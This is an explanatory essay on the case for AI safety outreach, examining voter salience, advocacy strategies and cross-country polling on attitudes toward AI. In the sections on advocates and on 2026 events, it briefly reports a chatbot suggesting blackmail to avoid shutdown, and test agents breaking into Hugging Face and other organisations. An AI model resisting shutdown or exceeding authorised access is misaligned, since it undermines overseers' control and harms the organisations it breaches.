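# Public attitudes toward AI and the case for AI safety outreach to voters and young people

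## The argument for outreach and what it assumes

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing severe harm. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They mainly associate this risk with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human performance at almost all mental tasks. Outreach here means organised efforts to inform or persuade people outside the field about AI risk, for example through videos, books or protests. Its usual goal is AI safety regulation, meaning rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as testing, audits, incident reporting, or limits on development. However, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that most AI experts in academia and industry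 see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

For about a decade, people in AI safety mostly addressed elites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade leading institutions that existential risk deserved their attention, and people who came through the resulting programmes took jobs in AI laboratories, think tanks and government. The field's best-known public statement came from these circles. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and the heads of three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis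 of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic).

The statement named no policy and gave readers nothing to do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) rates it the most successful effort so far at catching public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings raised public interest in regulation. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI. Search data are a crude measure, since people can hold a view without looking anything up, but the data suggest that a warning can become famous without engaging many people.

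### Five claims and one voter

The case for going to the public rests on five claims:

1. Many people are wary of AI.
2. People who are wary of AI support safety rules.
3. They will care enough to act on that support, above all when they vote.
4. Politicians will respond.
5. Outreach can strengthen one of these links at a reasonable cost.

Outreach only has to work at the weak steps in the chain. If most people already support a rule but hardly any of them would base their vote on it, persuading a few more to support it changes little.

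A hypothetical voter illustrates the difference between favourability, policy support and salience. Dana, who rents her apartment, tells a pollster that she is more concerned than excited about AI. Her answer is a measure of favourability, or how positively or negatively people rate AI overall. She also says companies should have to test powerful systems before release, which counts towards policy support, the share of people who say they back a stated rule. In November she votes for the candidate with the better plan on rent, without knowing what either candidate thinks about AI. AI has almost no salience for Dana, meaning that it matters very little compared with other issues when she votes. It would be accurate to count her in a headline about Americans demanding AI regulation, but the headline would mislead a candidate about what decides her vote.

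Political scientists have a standard way to write this down. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out a model in which a voter's satisfaction with a candidate falls with the distance between them on each issue, and each distance counts according to a weight:

$$U = a + B\sum_j b_j\,|S_j - Q_j|$$

Here $S_j$ is the voter's position on issue $j$, $Q_j$ is the candidate's, and $B$ is negative. The weights $b_j$ add up to one and represent salience in the sense that matters for elections. The general version also allows distance to count more than proportionally.

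Suppose Dana puts a weight of 0.60 on rent, 0.02 on AI, and the rest on issues where her two candidates agree. The first candidate stands 3 points from her on rent and 9 on AI, a weighted distance of 1.98. The second stands 4 points from her on rent and agrees with her completely on AI, a weighted distance of 2.40, so she votes for the first. If her weight on AI rises to 0.07 and her weight on the issues where the candidates agree falls to match, the first candidate's distance becomes 2.43 and she votes for the second.

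So AI can change a vote without being the voter's top concern. The candidates have to differ on AI, and the voter has to care about that difference enough to outweigh a preference for the other candidate on other issues. If both candidates hold the same position on AI, making the issue more salient won't affect Dana's choice between them.

Measuring the weights is harder. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and Wlezien argues that this question confuses how important an issue is with whether it is a problem. Rent could matter a great deal to Dana but not be a problem for her if her rent is low. The answer also depends on what else is going on. In his analysis of US data from 1973 to 2000, people named the economy more often when economic indicators worsened. A low rank for AI may therefore mean that voters don't care about it, or only that other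 things look worse this year.

### What the advocates propose

Advocates of outreach disagree about which link is weak. Noah Wilson, a writer on AI risk, thinks people lack information. He argues that safety research won't catch up with AI development unless development slows, that companies won't slow down on their own, and that only a mass movement can make governments intervene. In a pilot, he gave 100 Americans one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. After about three minutes' reading, 79% said they were more concerned, and around 80% said they were more supportive of regulation. This is weak evidence because he had no control group, he asked people to report their own change immediately after reading a text plainly meant to produce it, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and family. He also didn't measure whether anyone would act.

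Andrea Miotti, who runs the British nonprofit ControlAI, also speaks of an "awareness gap". His organisation pays established video creators to cover the subject. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of their output in that time deal with AI's effects on society.

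Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety. They and their two co-authors argue that the problem is the low priority the public gives AI. A June 2025 Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The four propose campaigning on jobs and children because they believe messages about extinction fail to mobilise people. They argue that the resulting "policy demand" can then help pass structural measures against the larger risks.

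PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI systems, believes much of the persuading is already done. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its US branch, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a pause is broadly popular and that his group's job is to "channel it into action". The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy organisation, says polls often show majority support for a policy years before politicians take it up, and gives marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. These examples are awkward because members of Congress still serve without term limits and the United States still has no universal health insurance, despite long-standing majority support.

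The Future of Life Institute's planned $1.2 million a year is small next to the more than $100 million with which Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on US elections, and it supports candidates who favour the AI industry. But watching a YouTube video may not change how someone votes, and outreach has drawbacks besides the money it takes. Drew Spartz, who makes videos on AI risk, told the Berkeley fellows about one that did poorly at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. People who want views have a reason to emphasise the most alarming accurate detail, and sometimes an inaccurate one.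 That is a risk for groups that depend on their credibility with officials.

### When public opinion moves policy

Research gives some support to the assumption that politicians respond to public opinion, with a large qualification about salience, the importance the public attaches to an issue. The sociologist Paul Burstein concluded in a 2003 review that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, that salience strengthens the effect, and that it remains strong after accounting for interest groups, parties and elites. He warned that the findings might not generalise far.

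The problem is which issues researchers study. In an endorsement of a later book by Burstein, the political scientist Stuart Soroka observes that work on opinion and policy tends to look only at salient issues, whereas the book takes a representative sample of policies. *Democracy's Denominator* starts from hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000, rather than from existing polls, and finds little or no relationship between opinion and policy across them. Pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, so studies that start from polls focus on the issues where politicians are most likely to listen to the public.

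The number of polls about AI is weak evidence of whether AI regulation is a salient issue. Frequent polling on a subject normally suggests that it is salient, but advocacy groups commission some of the AI polls because they want AI to become salient.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Butler, Walgrave and colleagues (2024), in *Politicians are better at estimating public opinion*, found that politicians judge opinion more accurately on issues they believe to be salient. On issues they consider less salient, they may therefore fail to act on a majority view partly because they don't know most voters hold it.

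Business has more influence over rules that few voters follow. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up his research on the rules for buying and selling companies in Europe and Japan: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." He calls bargaining over rules that get little public attention "quiet politics." Firms do well at it because officials defer to their expertise and hand technical questions to committees on which business people sit. Voters can upset this arrangement, but their attention is limited. According to *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), voters influence governments only when governments think they are paying attention, and the media carry that signal in both directions between voters and governments.

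On this account, outreach would be worth doing even if it changed nobody's opinion of AI, so long as it convinced officials that voters were paying attention. Public attention does not guarantee that business will lose, though. Culpepper cites two high-profile Swiss referendum campaigns with opposite results. Business lost the one on executive pay. In the other, on an inheritance tax, business associations said the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, the press repeated the claim, and opinion turned against the proposal. Unity seems to help firms a good deal, but AI companies are currently divided. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and others accuse the safety community of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

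Suppose that all of this works and a law passes. Demand for further law may then fall. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, models the public's appetite for more of a policy, $R$, as the gap between the level it prefers, $P^*$, and the level it has, $P$:

$$R = P^* - P, \qquad \Delta R = \Delta P^* - \Delta P$$

If the public wants regulation at 7 on an invented scale from 0 to 10, and the law stands at 2, the demand for more is 5. A modest law that moves policy to 5 cuts that demand to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Wlezien tested this idea on US spending, using annual surveys from the 1970s to 1991 that asked whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and five social programmes. Support for more spending fell when appropriations rose, and vice versa.

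Under this model, a weak law could use up the public pressure needed for a stronger one, so advocates have reason to be careful about easy early wins. A government that strips rules away should increase demand for them. But Wlezien expected the thermostat to work only where policy is clear and salient to the public, a condition that budgets meet much better than AI law does. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien report that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the public as a whole picks it up. If the news hardly covers AI legislation, people may keep asking for rules that already exist, or may feel reassured by rules that do very little.

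### The case for leaving it to insiders

The rival view is that experts and insiders achieve more by working with officials than outreach does. Transformer credits this approach with the Biden administration's executive order on AI of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

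Culpepper's theory offers a reason. Advising officials on questions that few voters follow is itself quiet politics. Groups other than firms can succeed at it, as he notes Danish trade unions do, and AI safety experts did well while industry had little reason to fight them. But once companies decide to contest a rule in private too, they bring more money and usually more technical staff.

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the fullest argument against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He says movements hold together around fixed demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed to call for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have an unworkable demand today. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count deaths. The risk of extinction cannot be measured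 that way, so an AI safety movement cannot tell whether it is winning or agree on when to change course. Leicht also expects anti-corporate and environmental causes to take over the movement.

His more original point is that politicians treat a few thousand angry callers as a sample of a much larger mood, so if it comes out that funders recruited the callers, the calls are no evidence of that mood. Politicians may then go on to discount people who called unprompted. His example is the attempt in 2025 to bar US states from regulating AI. Ninety-nine senators voted to strike the measure after an outcry that appeared to be grassroots, and he doubts that it would have influenced them as much if safety groups had visibly organised it. The episode supports both sides, because politicians responded to public opinion on AI, but they did so without an organised safety movement behind that opinion.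 Stopping a measure is also usually easier than passing one, so the vote is weaker evidence about the prospects for a new safety law.

Leicht instead proposes narrow groups that speak for real constituencies, such as artists on copyright or young people on sexual abuse material. This sounds close to the plan of Trippenbach and colleagues to campaign on jobs and children, but they expect concern about everyday harms to build support for structural measures against AI risk. Leicht replies that many policies that do nothing about severe risk would satisfy people who want AI regulated, and that vaguer demands make it easier for a legislator to choose one of those policies. Neither side has shown which outcome is more common.

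Polarisation worries people in both camps. De Simone says that climate change became a partisan issue in the United States and that his movement must avoid this "at all costs". Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks money flowing to the opposing AI camps has already polarised the field, so that policymakers now see AI safety as something to support or oppose. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

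Radicals can also help moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gives the example of Insulate Britain. She says the public disliked its roadblocks, but the group raised the profile of home insulation enough for more moderate groups to win policy changes. Leicht accepts that research supports this effect where the public can tell moderates and radicals apart, but he argues that this is unlikely in AI safety because the two share funders.

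### Reading the polls

Much of the evidence on wariness and support comes from polls. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, from the formula $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ with $p$ at one half; a subgroup of 100 gives nearly 10. For the change between two polls of 1,000, the margin is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may not reflect a real change in opinion. The formula covers only random sampling error. People who join online panels may also differ from those who don't, which pollsters try to correct by weighting. Wording can matter more than either source of error. Some people agree with whatever statement a survey presents (acquiescence bias), so "Do you agree that AI should be regulated?" will tend to draw more support than a choice between two opposed positions. A question about whether there is "too little"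 regulation measures the gap in Wlezien's model between the policy people want and the policy they have, so the answers can change when the law changes. Sponsors also matter because they choose the questions and decide which answers to publish. The AI Policy Institute, the source of many US figures, advocates slower AI development. Its numbers may still be right, but its position is a reason to look for the same result from a pollster with no stake in the issue. Patterson's *Transcript: Public Opinion Lecture* notes that Gallup's final election polls have come within two points of the result on average, but polls about AI audits have no election result to be checked against.

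The date of a poll matters more than usual in 2026 because several events that year may have changed attitudes toward AI. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the number of agents that joined in at about 700 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace of development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman said that he agreed. If an October poll shows more wariness than a June one, these events are at least as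 likely a cause as outreach.

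## How people in different countries feel about AI

The case for outreach starts from the claim that many people are wary of AI. Polls support this in the United States and most other English-speaking countries. Elsewhere, results depend on how pollsters word the question and whom they reach, and headlines can contradict each other. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, people who were mainly concerned outnumbered people who were mainly excited in 23 of them. A September 2026 poll of 37 countries found that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34.

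### What the pollsters asked

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, conducted the 25-country survey. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and with 5,023 Americans that June. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The median shares across the countries were 34% more concerned, 42% equally both and 16% more excited. In the United States 50% were more concerned and 10% more excited, while in South Korea only 16% were more concerned.

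Pew aimed for nationally representative samples, interviewing people by phone in most of the richer countries and face to face in the poorer ones. This is about as good as international polling gets, but the cumulative response rate for the US survey was 3%, so the American figures rely heavily on weighting.

For its annual AI Monitor, the polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It asked whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and whether such products made them excited. People could agree with both statements, and many did. On average across the countries, 50% were nervous and 51% were excited.

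In 2026, Ipsos found that the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products had fallen in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* highlights an earlier rise in that share, from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, as a sign of growing optimism. The report takes most of its international figures on attitudes from the 2025 Ipsos survey.

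Gallup's September 2026 poll asked about emotions. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that an average of 72% of people felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Gallup therefore counts curiosity as a positive feeling, although people can be curious about something they fear. It ran the poll with Microsoft, which sells AI products. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) sums up the result as optimism outweighing concern, with high worry in Western countries.

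Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a survey published in June 2026. (It is unrelated to Public First Action, a US political group that Anthropic funds.) GZERO Media reports that just over a third of people ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. AI ranked low in the Seismic survey, but the two surveys gave people different lists of issues, and an issue's rank depends on what else is on the list. Neither ranking measures how much AI affects the way people vote.

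### Concerned or nervous?

The table below compares the answers published by Poushter and colleagues with those from Ipsos. Net excitement is the share who are excited minus the share who are concerned or nervous. The last column gives the share who told Pew they had some or a lot of trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively.

| Country | Pew 2025: more concerned | Pew: more excited | Pew: net | Ipsos 2026: nervous | Ipsos: excited | Ipsos: net | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) |
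|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | −40 | 64% | 33% | −31 | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | −38 | 45% | 47% | +2 | 37% |
| Australia | 49% | 13% | −36 | 67% | 36% | −31 | 65% |
| Brazil* | 48% | 10% | −38 | 41% | 52% | +11 | 36% |
| Canada | 45% | 9% | −36 | 67% | 26% | −41 | 64% |
| Britain | 39% | 13% | −26 | 62% | 29% | −33 | 57% |
| Indonesia* | 32% | 14% | −18 | 43% | 76% | +33 | 74% |
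| Germany | 29% | 17% | −12 | 41% | 37% | −4 | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | −12 | 31% | 47% | +16 | 41% |
| India* | 19% | 16% | −3 | 63% | 79% | +16 | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | +6 | 40% | 74% | +34 | 55% |

*Ipsos describes its samples in these countries as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population.

The United States, Italy and Canada are nearly tied on Pew's question, at −40, −38 and −36. On the Ipsos questions, Canada is at −41, the United States at −31 and Italy at +2. Ipsos considers its samples in all three countries representative of adults under 75, so an excess of educated city dwellers can't explain the difference.

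The chance to agree with both Ipsos statements doesn't explain it either. Suppose that a share $e$ of people are only excited, $n$ are only nervous and $b$ are both. Ipsos reports the totals $E = e + b$ and $N = n + b$, so

$$E - N = (e + b) - (n + b) = e - n$$

People who are both excited and nervous cancel out of the net score, leaving the share who are only excited minus the share who are only nervous. This is close to what Pew's question measures. If "concerned" and "nervous" meant the same thing to people, the two net scores should be similar.

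The Pew and Ipsos figures for Italy are 40 points apart. The year between the surveys can explain little of this gap, since the share of excited Italians moved by only 2 points between the 2025 and 2026 Ipsos surveys. It is more likely that people understood the questions differently, though nobody has tested this. Pew asked about concern, which can be a judgement about society, while Ipsos asked about nervousness, which is a personal feeling. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, while Ipsos asked about products and services. An Italian might think AI is bad for Italy but feel calm about the translation app on her phone.

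Across the 22 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two net scores is about 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the countries' relative positions. The surveys therefore broadly agree on which countries are more positive about AI, but a ranking based on either one is only approximate.

Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, and a country can be above average on both or below average on both. India is the second most excited of the 32 countries and also among the five most nervous. Israel is the least nervous, but its people are less excited than average. A campaigner who saw only the net scores might conclude that Indians had few worries about AI.

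### Is the United States an outlier?

On Pew's question, Italy (50%), Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%) are all within 3 points of the United States, too close to tell apart with confidence. Among the Ipsos countries, the share of people who are nervous is slightly higher in Canada, Australia and New Zealand than in the United States, and slightly lower in Ireland and Britain. Only 38% of Americans see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, but the share is the same in Britain, France and the Netherlands, and lower in Germany and Canada.

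Americans are the most negative about AI on some questions. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that they are the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, though only by a small margin (40%, against 38% of Canadians). Cave reports that the United States had the highest level of concern of the 37 countries in Gallup's poll, with only 36% of Americans thinking AI would be mostly helpful rather than harmful. Most of the next six countries were also Western and high-income, including Britain, Ireland, Canada and New Zealand.

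The United States is close to the negative end whichever way pollsters ask. Italy and Brazil look as worried as the United States on Pew's question but fairly relaxed on the Ipsos ones. Canada is about as consistently negative as the United States, and Australia is nearly as consistent. "Outlier" therefore describes this group of English-speaking countries better than it describes the United States alone.

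Two other surveys find a similar divide between English speakers and continental Europeans. YouGov found English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than western European ones. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports on a survey by the polling company Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. In that survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so outreach there would reach many people who haven't made up their minds.

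### The American trend

Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. That rise is far larger than sampling error could produce, since the 2025 survey's margin of error was 1.6 points either way.

Ipsos reports that nervousness about AI is higher than it was five years ago in every country it surveys, and that almost all of the increase came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread. This happened in countries with and without organised campaigns about AI risk. The arrival of a product that millions of people could try, and the news coverage of it, seem more likely causes than outreach by a few nonprofits.

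More recent readings suggest that Americans have not warmed to AI since 2025. The share who told Ipsos that AI products excited them fell 5 points between 2025 and 2026, to 33%. That drop is barely large enough to take seriously, because the margin of error for a change between two Ipsos samples of this size is also about 5 points. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports a clearer shift. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose 7 points in two years. It was 64% in 2024, which implies about 71% now. Gallup's 36% who see AI as mostly helpful is the newest figure, but Gallup asked a different question from Pew, so its result can't extend the series that began in 2021.

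The Office for National Statistics has asked British adults since November 2023 whether AI will benefit them. The share who agree has hardly changed, from 38% then to 36% in June 2026. Over the same period, the share who neither agree nor disagree fell from 47% to 37%, and the share who disagree rose from 14% to its highest level so far. People with no view seem to have become sceptical while most optimists kept their view, but the surveys used separate samples, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds.

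### What people are wary of

People can be wary of AI without believing that it could kill everyone. When YouGov asked people in Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% included robots or AI, depending on the country, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. The incidents of summer 2026 might have changed people's answers, but the gap was very wide.

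Americans also tend to expect slower AI progress than experts do. In a Forecasting Research Institute panel reported by Stanford HAI, the public expected slower progress in 71% of the cases where the two groups disagreed about how capable AI would become. The public is also much less optimistic about AI's effect on work. In 2024 Pew surveys, 73% of US-based AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of US adults.

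So the typical worried American expects AI to do harm but doesn't expect it to become very powerful. This is awkward for groups whose main concern is superintelligence, because much of the public's considerable wariness has little to do with that risk. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports that Americans' growing worries in Public First's poll were about AI's use of resources, automation of jobs and misinformation online.

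### Why countries differ

The most common explanation for the differences between countries is national income. The Economics Observatory looked at Ipsos data from an earlier AI Index and found that people in every country with a GDP per head below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The most cautious countries were rich, although Singapore was both rich and optimistic. The Observatory also cites a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic effects.

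The Ipsos survey may exaggerate enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries. Ipsos warns that in 15 of its 32 countries, the people it reaches online are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. Those 15 include 11 of the 12 most excited countries, all except South Korea. They also include every middle-income country in the survey except Argentina, the only one where Ipsos calls its sample representative. In Argentina 43% of people are excited, the lowest figure for any middle-income country. One country proves little, but we would expect this result if the online samples in the others were exaggerating enthusiasm.

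Pew's survey gives a better check because Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine of its middle-income countries. The median share who were mainly excited was 16% in those countries and 15.5% in the 16 high-income countries. The equivalent medians in the Ipsos data are about two thirds and about 40%. Part of the difference between the two surveys must come from their wording, so it doesn't measure the sampling problem precisely. But the large gap in excitement between rich and poor countries disappears in Pew's better samples. A smaller gap in concern remains, with medians of 36% in the high-income countries and 31% in the middle-income ones, and more people in the poorer countries gave no answer (26% in India and 20% in both Nigeria and Turkey).

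Some evidence makes it less likely that the samples explain all the differences between countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 47-country online study that also found poorer countries ahead, in this case on AI training and literacy. Stanford HAI notes that the study's country differences held up after the researchers controlled for age and education. However, controlling for education doesn't make online volunteers representative of people in rural India, for example.

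A country's income also predicts some worries better than others. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that people in richer countries are more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs and widen inequality. But *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compared concern about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery in 29 countries, using 2024 data. The Philippines, which is not a rich country, had the highest concern on all three.

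The reasons a country's income might affect attitudes toward AI are mostly guesswork. The Economics Observatory reports three suggestions, which it says are hard to test: poorer countries see AI as a way to catch up, generative AI threatens the office work common in rich countries, and workers in rich countries know more about computers and so see the dangers more clearly. The last suggestion fits poorly with polling within countries. In many of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Gallup found a similar pattern for use. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried AI.

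These figures are also relevant to the "awareness gap" that Miotti wants to close. They give a reason to doubt that people who learn more about AI will automatically become more worried; the effect presumably depends on what they learn. But the figures don't show that information makes people calmer, because enthusiasts probably use AI more and seek out news about it.

#### Trust in government

People who don't trust their government to regulate AI have more reason to worry about it. Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 of 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group trusted their country to do this, compared with 16% of the concerned group.

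The link also appears between countries, but it is weaker. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between trusting one's own country to regulate AI and being mainly concerned is about −0.5. It falls to about −0.4 without India, where 89% trust their country. Australians and Canadians trust their countries more than average but are among the most worried, and the Japanese have little trust but few worries.

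It isn't clear whether trust in regulators makes people excited about AI or the reverse. People who were mainly excited about AI were also more likely to trust the EU, the United States and China to regulate it, so some of them may be trusting in general, or so relaxed about AI that they expect any regulator to cope. Party loyalty also affects trust. In March 2025, soon after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. This trust could change after an election even if AI and the rules stayed the same.

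The wording also makes a big difference here. Stanford HAI reports that the United States had the lowest trust of any country in the 2025 Ipsos survey, with 31% agreeing that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Japan was almost the same, at 32%. In Pew's survey, which ran in the United States during the same weeks, 44% of Americans expressed some or a lot of trust, and Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan all scored lower. It is safer to say that Americans have low trust than that they have the lowest in the world.

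#### Jobs and technology companies

Fear of losing one's own job poorly explains national differences in attitudes toward AI. Ipsos found that 64% of Thais and 58% of Indians thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% of Americans, yet Thailand and India are among the three countries most excited about AI. Americans worry more about other people's jobs, and 55% expect AI to make the job market worse. Diego-Rosell told Cave that people in the "worried West" often believe AI might be good for them personally but is less likely to be good for their country.

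South Koreans are much more excited about AI products than Americans (74% against 33%), and fear of job losses doesn't explain the difference. Both countries are rich, around seven in ten adults in each expect AI to cost jobs, and 55% in each expect it to make the job market worse. Trust in technology companies is also similar, at least on the one measure that Ipsos provides: 36% of Koreans and 34% of Americans trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data.

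South Koreans and Americans differ in how they expect AI to affect their country's economy. In South Korea, 39% think AI will improve the national economy and 20% think it will harm it. In the United States, 24% expect improvement and 40% expect harm. Ipsos reports a strong correlation across countries between excitement about AI and expecting it to help the national economy. Koreans may see job losses as necessary for national success, while Americans doubt that the gains will reach people like them. However, expecting AI to help the economy is almost a favourable view of AI in itself, so the correlation may be weak evidence of what causes excitement.

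In Ipsos' comparison of US and global attitudes, the company's American analysts argue that AI feeds a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". The AI Monitor gives this idea less support, since it finds a much weaker correlation between thinking the economy is rigged and what people expect AI to do for the economy. The explanation could still be right for Americans even if it doesn't explain differences between countries, but nobody has shown that it is.

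Social Europe suggests that continental Europeans are calmer about AI because Europe isn't leading the race to build advanced AI, AI-related job losses haven't begun there, and there has been less local opposition to data centres. Some 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, and the figure in the European countries was between a third and a half of that. The data centre explanation is plausible, but people could just as easily oppose data centres because they already dislike AI. None of these explanations has been properly tested.

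#### Habits of answering

Acquiescence bias, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, may also be stronger in some countries than in others. This matters particularly for the Ipsos survey, which asks people to agree or disagree. Two of its statements are hard to reconcile, so the share of people who agreed with both gives a rough check for the bias. In India, 67% agreed with "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway", and 63% agreed with "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work". Those shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% must have agreed with both. In China the minimum is 31%. In the United States the shares were 49% and 23%, so possibly no one agreed with both.

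This suggests that India's figures of 79% excited and 63% nervous are both too high. The net score should be more reliable, because people who agree with everything add equally to both figures and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Pew's question avoids the problem by making people choose, but it offers an easy middle option, which 61% of Koreans picked, compared with only 37% of Italians and Brazilians. We can't tell from these surveys whether Koreans have more mixed feelings than Italians or just prefer moderate answers.

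### Differences within countries

These differences between countries are small compared with the differences between people in the same country. Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes. Pew's survey gives a similar result, even though the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI ranges from 16% to 50% across its 25 countries. If we weight those countries equally, a person's country accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether they are mainly concerned.

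Opinion is divided even in the countries at the extremes. Half of Americans are mainly concerned about AI, so knowing that someone is American doesn't help much in predicting their view. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned, a gap about as wide as the one between the United States and the median country.

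## Whether people who are wary of AI support regulating it

The case for outreach also relies on the claim that people who are wary of AI support safety rules. Most of them do, but so do most people who aren't particularly wary. Wariness is therefore a poor predictor of whether people support regulation, though it better predicts how strict they want it to be. Support also depends heavily on the question asked, so a campaigner can find results that put anywhere from just under half to 85% of the public on the cautious side.

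### How much support there is

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Its client, the Future of Life Institute, has called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe.

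Respondents also chose between positions on expert-level AI and on superintelligence, which the survey called "superhuman AI." Expert-level AI could pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. For expert-level AI, 56% said that companies should never develop it or should do so only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. For superintelligence, 64% chose one of these positions, including 30% who said never. These results are probably a better guide to people's views than the support for a pause, because respondents had to choose one position instead of rating each policy separately.

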